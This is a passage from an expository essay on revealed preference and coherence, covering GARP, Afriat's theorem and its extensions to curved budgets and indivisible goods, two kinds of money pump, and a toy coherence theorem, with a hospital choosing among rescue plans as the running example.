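A planner who meets Harsanyi's conditions has a fixed ranking, but two people who bargain may not have one as a pair. So when an agent's weights change, we have to look at its choices to find out whether it has a fixed ranking.

### Shoppers with a budget

Economists developed such a test for shoppers. An observer records the shop's prices and the shopper's purchases on several occasions. If the shopper spends the whole budget each time, the shop's own prices support every purchase, because no affordable bundle costs more. The test therefore checks whether the purchases are consistent with one another.

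A purchased bundle is revealed to be at least as good as any bundle that would have cost no more at the time, and strictly better than any that would have cost less, since the shopper could have afforded the cheaper bundle plus a little more of everything. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out any chain of these comparisons that leads from a bundle back to itself and includes at least one strict comparison.

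In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved a theorem about finite records of this kind. Let xₜ be the bundle that the shopper bought on occasion t, and pₜ the prices. In the version that Dziewulski and colleagues prove, the following statements are equivalent:

- Some preference explains all the purchases, and for every bundle there is a better one arbitrarily close to it.
- The purchases satisfy GARP.
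- There are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ with uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of occasions s and t.
- A continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function explains all the purchases.

The third statement gives a recipe for the utility function in the fourth. A computer can find the numbers by linear programming, and we then define

U(x) = minₜ [uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (x − xₜ)].

If a bundle y was affordable on occasion t, then pₜ · (y − xₜ) is zero or less, so U(y) is at most uₜ. The inequalities ensure that U(xₜ) is at least uₜ. The shopper therefore couldn't have afforded a bundle with higher utility than xₜ.

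With only two goods, comparing purchases two at a time is enough to find every violation of GARP. The same check would miss the hospital's cycle, because no two of its choices among A, C and D conflict, and the cycle appears only when all three are taken together.

Afriat's theorem implies that if any reasonable preference explains a shopper's purchases, a concave utility function explains them too, so this kind of record can never show that a shopper's preferences aren't convex. For example, someone with utility x² + y² prefers ten apples or ten oranges to five of each, and spends the whole budget on the cheaper fruit. So does someone with utility x + y, whose preferences are convex. When the prices are equal, the first person still buys only one kind of fruit, and the second is equally happy with any split of the budget, including spending it all on one kind. Paul Samuelson wrote in 1950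 that such non-convex points are "shrouded in eternal darkness" in a competitive market.

The hospital's choices can reveal nonconvex preferences. Suppose it picks A over D, and also picks C over D. If its preferences were convex, the mix of A and C, (5, 5), would be at least as good as the worse of the two. D saves one more person in each group than the mix does, so D would be better than the worse of A and C. But the hospital ranked both at least as high as D, so its preferences aren't convex. They are still coherent, because the utility function x² + y² fits these choices, giving A and C 100 and D 72.

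### Budgets with curved edges

Bulk discounts can bend a shopper's budget line, and tax rates that rise with income can bend the budget line of a person choosing between work and leisure. *Afriat's Theorem for General Budget Sets* (Forges and Minelli, 2006) extended the theorem to these cases, and *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention* (2021) restates the conditions. Each set of affordable bundles must be bounded and contain its edge, a smaller bundle must be affordable whenever a larger one is, and the chosen bundle must lie on the edge. In this version of GARP, a comparison is strict when the rejected bundle lies inside the edge. Under these conditions, a continuous and increasing utility function explains the choices exactly when they satisfy GARP.

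But this utility function needn't be concave. Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock (2012) illustrate this with a diagram in *Revealed preference analysis for convex rationalizations on nonlinear budget sets*, and a similar example can be given with numbers. Suppose an agent chooses (3, 1) from the non-negative bundles (x, y) with x² + 2y² ≤ 11, and (1, 3) from those with 2x² + y² ≤ 11. Neither bundle was available when the other was chosen, so GARP holds.

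Suppose the agent's preferences are convex and rank more above less, and that (3, 1) is no better than (1, 3). Then every mix of the two bundles is at least as good as (3, 1). One such mix is (2.5, 1.5), which lies strictly inside the first budget, since 6.25 + 4.5 is 10.75. The agent chose (3, 1) when it could have had more of both goods than in this mix, so (3, 1) must be better than the mix, which is a contradiction. If (1, 3) is the worse bundle, (1.5, 2.5) leads to the same contradiction on the second budget. So no such preferences can explain these two choices, but the utility function xᵏ + yᵏ does, with k equal to 2 − log₃2, or about 1.37.

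Cherchye and colleagues describe two cases that Rosa Matzkin worked out in 1991. In the first, the budgets are co-convex, meaning that the bundles outside each budget form a convex set. A concave utility function can then explain any choices that satisfy GARP, as with straight budget lines. In the second, exactly one straight line (or flat surface) through each chosen bundle has the whole budget on one side. The test replaces each budget with everything on that side of the line, then checks GARP. In the example above, the lines are 3x + 2y = 11 and 2x + 3y = 11. Each chosen bundle costs only 9 at the other's prices, so the choices violate GARP under the new budgets.

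Cherchye and colleagues (2014) proved a general result that covers both cases. They enlarge each budget to a co-convex one that still excludes every bundle with more of all goods than the chosen bundle. There may be many ways to do this. The table gives the exact conditions.

| Shape of the budgets | When an increasing, continuous utility function exists | When a concave one exists |
| --- | --- | --- |
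| Straight edges | GARP holds | GARP holds |
| Co-convex | GARP holds | GARP holds |
| On one side of a unique line through the chosen bundle | GARP holds | GARP holds after the line replaces the edge |
| Any closed set that allows the agent to discard goods | GARP holds | Some co-convex enlargement of the budgets satisfies GARP |

Linear programming can check the last condition when each budget is a finite union of convex pieces with flat sides.

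The last row also depends on continuity. *Revealed Convex Preference* (Quah and Tang, 2026) gives an example of two choices that a convex and increasing preference can explain but no continuous one can, and for which no suitable co-convex enlargement exists. The paper therefore corrects the 2014 theorem for the case where the utility function may be discontinuous.

The paper's test works for a finite number of choices from menus of any shape, including lists of indivisible plans. If an agent's preferences are convex, the worst option in any group of chosen options can't be better than a mix of the group, or than anything the agent has ranked above such a mix. If every option in some group is revealed to be better than one of these, none of them can be the worst, so no convex and increasing preference fits the choices. The hospital that picked A and C over D fails the test on the group containing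 A and C, because both are revealed to be better than (5, 5). An algorithm can run the test in at most as many rounds as there are chosen options.

By contrast, a convex preference explains the choice of B over A and C, as the concave function √x + √y showed. A hospital can therefore have convex preferences and make a choice that no prices support, or have non-convex preferences and make only choices that prices support.

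Indivisible goods cause a different problem for GARP itself. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a shopper who buys only whole units. At prices of 3 and 2, the shopper buys one unit of the first good, and at prices of 2 and 3, one unit of the second. Each time, the other good would have been cheaper, so these choices violate GARP. Yet the shopper's utility is the total number of units, and $3 could buy at most one. Choosing the cheaper good would have left the shopper with a dollar that couldn't buy anything, so the shopper lost no utility by spending it.

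GARP applies again if the shopper can spend spare money on something divisible. When all the goods are indivisible, *Afriat's Theorem for Indivisible Goods* (Forges and Iehlé, 2013) replaces GARP with a discrete version. An observer who applied ordinary GARP to an agency with a fixed budget and indivisible programmes could wrongly judge it incoherent.

### Two kinds of money pump

A trader can use a money pump to profit from shoppers who violate GARP, but also from some who satisfy it. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality*, distinguish two kinds of pump and prove what the absence of each means.

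In their model, the trader can buy and sell at the shop's prices. In each period, the trader sells the shopper the bundle the shopper wants and buys a bundle that the shopper wants in another period. By the end, the trader has bought and sold the same goods, so any money left over is profit. Lanier and colleagues give two examples, each with two goods and two periods.

| | First shopper | Second shopper |
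| --- | --- | --- |
| Period 1 prices | (1, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Period 1 purchase | (1, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Period 2 prices | (2, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Period 2 purchase | (2, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Trader's profit in period 1 | $1 | −$2 |
| Trader's profit in period 2 | $1 | $4 |
| Total profit | $2 | $2 |

In period 1, the first shopper pays $5 for one unit of the first good and two of the second, when two of the first and one of the second would have cost $4. In period 2, the shopper pays $5 for that other bundle, when the original one would have cost $4. Each bundle is revealed to be better than the other, so no increasing utility function explains the purchases. The trader makes a dollar each time.

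The second shopper buys more when prices are higher. In period 1, the trader sells one unit of each good for $2 and buys two of each for $4. In period 2, the trader sells those two units of each for $8 and buys one of each for $4. The trader again makes a total profit of $2, but has to lose money in period 1 to earn it.

This shopper needn't be irrational. Lanier and colleagues suggest these might be festive goods, which people want more of during the season even at higher prices. The utility function x + y also explains both purchases, because (1, 1) is among the best bundles that $2 can buy in period 1 and (2, 2) is among the best that $8 can buy in period 2.

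Their first theorem concerns pumps of any kind, including those in which the trader loses money in some rounds. A shopper's purchases rule out every such pump exactly when some utility function U explains them in either of two ways. In the additive version, the shopper has one budget for all periods and maximises the sum of U over them. In the quasilinear version, the shopper maximises U(x) minus the amount spent in each period, with no budget limit. The two versions explain exactly the same records.

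Their second theorem concerns pumps in which the trader profits overall and never loses money in any round. Such a pump exists exactly when the purchases violate GARP, and so exactly when ordinary utility maximisation cannot explain them.

The two theorems differ in how they treat λₜ in Afriat's inequalities, which is roughly the value of an extra dollar in period t. Ordinary utility maximisation allows λₜ to vary between periods, while the quasilinear version fixes it at 1. For the second shopper, the inequalities require u₂ − u₁ to be at least 4λ₂ and at most 2λ₁. If λ₁ = 2 and λ₂ = 1, a difference of 4 satisfies both. If both λs equal 1, the difference must be at least 4 and at most 2, which is impossible.

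If being "money-pump proof" is a test of coherence, it must mean that no trader can profit from the agent without losing money in at least one round. The earlier proof that a hospital with a fixed, increasing utility function can't be pumped relied on a similar restriction, since the hospital had to find every swap acceptable when it was made. If the trader is allowed to lose money in some rounds, he can also profit from coherent agents that value money differently at different times. The second shopper pays the trader exactly what the shop would have charged, and the trader profits by buying goods while they are cheap and selling them later.

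The broader pump does show waste if the results can be pooled. The second shopper could have bought the same goods for $8 instead of $10 by buying two units of each good in period 1 and one of each in period 2. This is a real saving if it doesn't matter which bundle the shopper uses in which period. Similarly, the two wards could save more people by running A and C than by running B twice, provided that only the totals mattered.

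An agent that no trader can pump in either way need not have fixed prices between goods. For example, suppose a shopper maximises √x + √y minus the amount spent. At prices of $0.25 and $0.50, the shopper buys (4, 1), and with the prices reversed, (1, 4). A trader who tried to exploit this would lose $0.75 in each period. But the shopper values a unit of the first good at half a unit of the second at (4, 1), and at two units at (1, 4). The first theorem requires the value of money to be constant but lets the values of the other goods vary.

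Lanier and colleagues also use pumps to measure how far an agent is from being consistent. The most a trader can extract equals the least money an additive maximiser could have wasted by making the same purchases, and also the least utility a quasilinear maximiser could have lost. Both losses are calculated using the utility function most favourable to the shopper. The most a trader can extract is $2 for both shoppers in the table. If the trader may never lose money in a round, this amount stays at $2 for the first shopper but falls to zero for the second, and corresponding versions of the other two measures fall with it.

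Earlier measures treated each violation of GARP separately. One averages the money a trader could extract from each violation. In an example with three purchases, a small change removes two of the four violations but raises the average from $1.50 to $2, so the shopper looks worse after becoming more consistent. The new measure stays at $2 because the trader's best strategy never used the violations that disappeared.

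### What the utility is over

Wentworth, who proposed resources as a measuring stick for utility, returns to the charge of emptiness in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024). The paper considers a system that moves from state to state in a fixed number of steps, with each next state completely determined by the current state and the system's action. Only the final state has any value.

Suppose a hospital can switch freely between plans A, B and C each morning, and carries out whichever plan it holds on the last day. If its policy is never to switch, it keeps A when it could have B, and keeps B when it could have A. If it is choosing as well as possible, A and B must therefore be equally good. The same reasoning applies to C, so the policy is optimal only if all three plans are equally good to end with.

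Another hospital always gives up C but keeps A or B if it already has one. Its choices require A and B to be equally good but allow C to be worse, so values that aren't all equal can explain them. According to the theorem, a policy is optimal only for equal values if and only if chains of conflicting choices, like those between A and B, link every final state to every other.

The proof involves no trader, so the result holds even if nobody is trying to exploit the agent. The theorem also extends to agents that are only nearly optimal. If a policy always comes within a small amount of the best achievable value, a conflict between two final states shows that their values are nearly equal. But the setting has no uncertainty, and the proof fails if the agent doesn't know which state it is in.

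The result depends on the assumption that nothing before the end has value. If the hospital also gets value from each day it sticks to its plan, never switching is optimal, and suitable daily rewards can make any other policy optimal too. Wentworth concludes that a claim about coherence has content only when it specifies what the utility is defined over.

The same is true of the choices in this section. The second shopper fails the stricter money-pump test if utility depends only on the amounts in each bundle and adds up over one overall budget. If the shopper values the goods more in the festive season, an additive utility function can explain both purchases. A hospital that picks B from {A, B, C} and A from {A, B} might care which plans it turned down. It might think that saving only children is harder to defend when it could have saved only old people. "A, with C refused" and "A, with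 C unavailable" would then be different outcomes, and its two choices wouldn't conflict. A critic who calls the hospital incoherent assumes that it cares only about how many children and old people survive.
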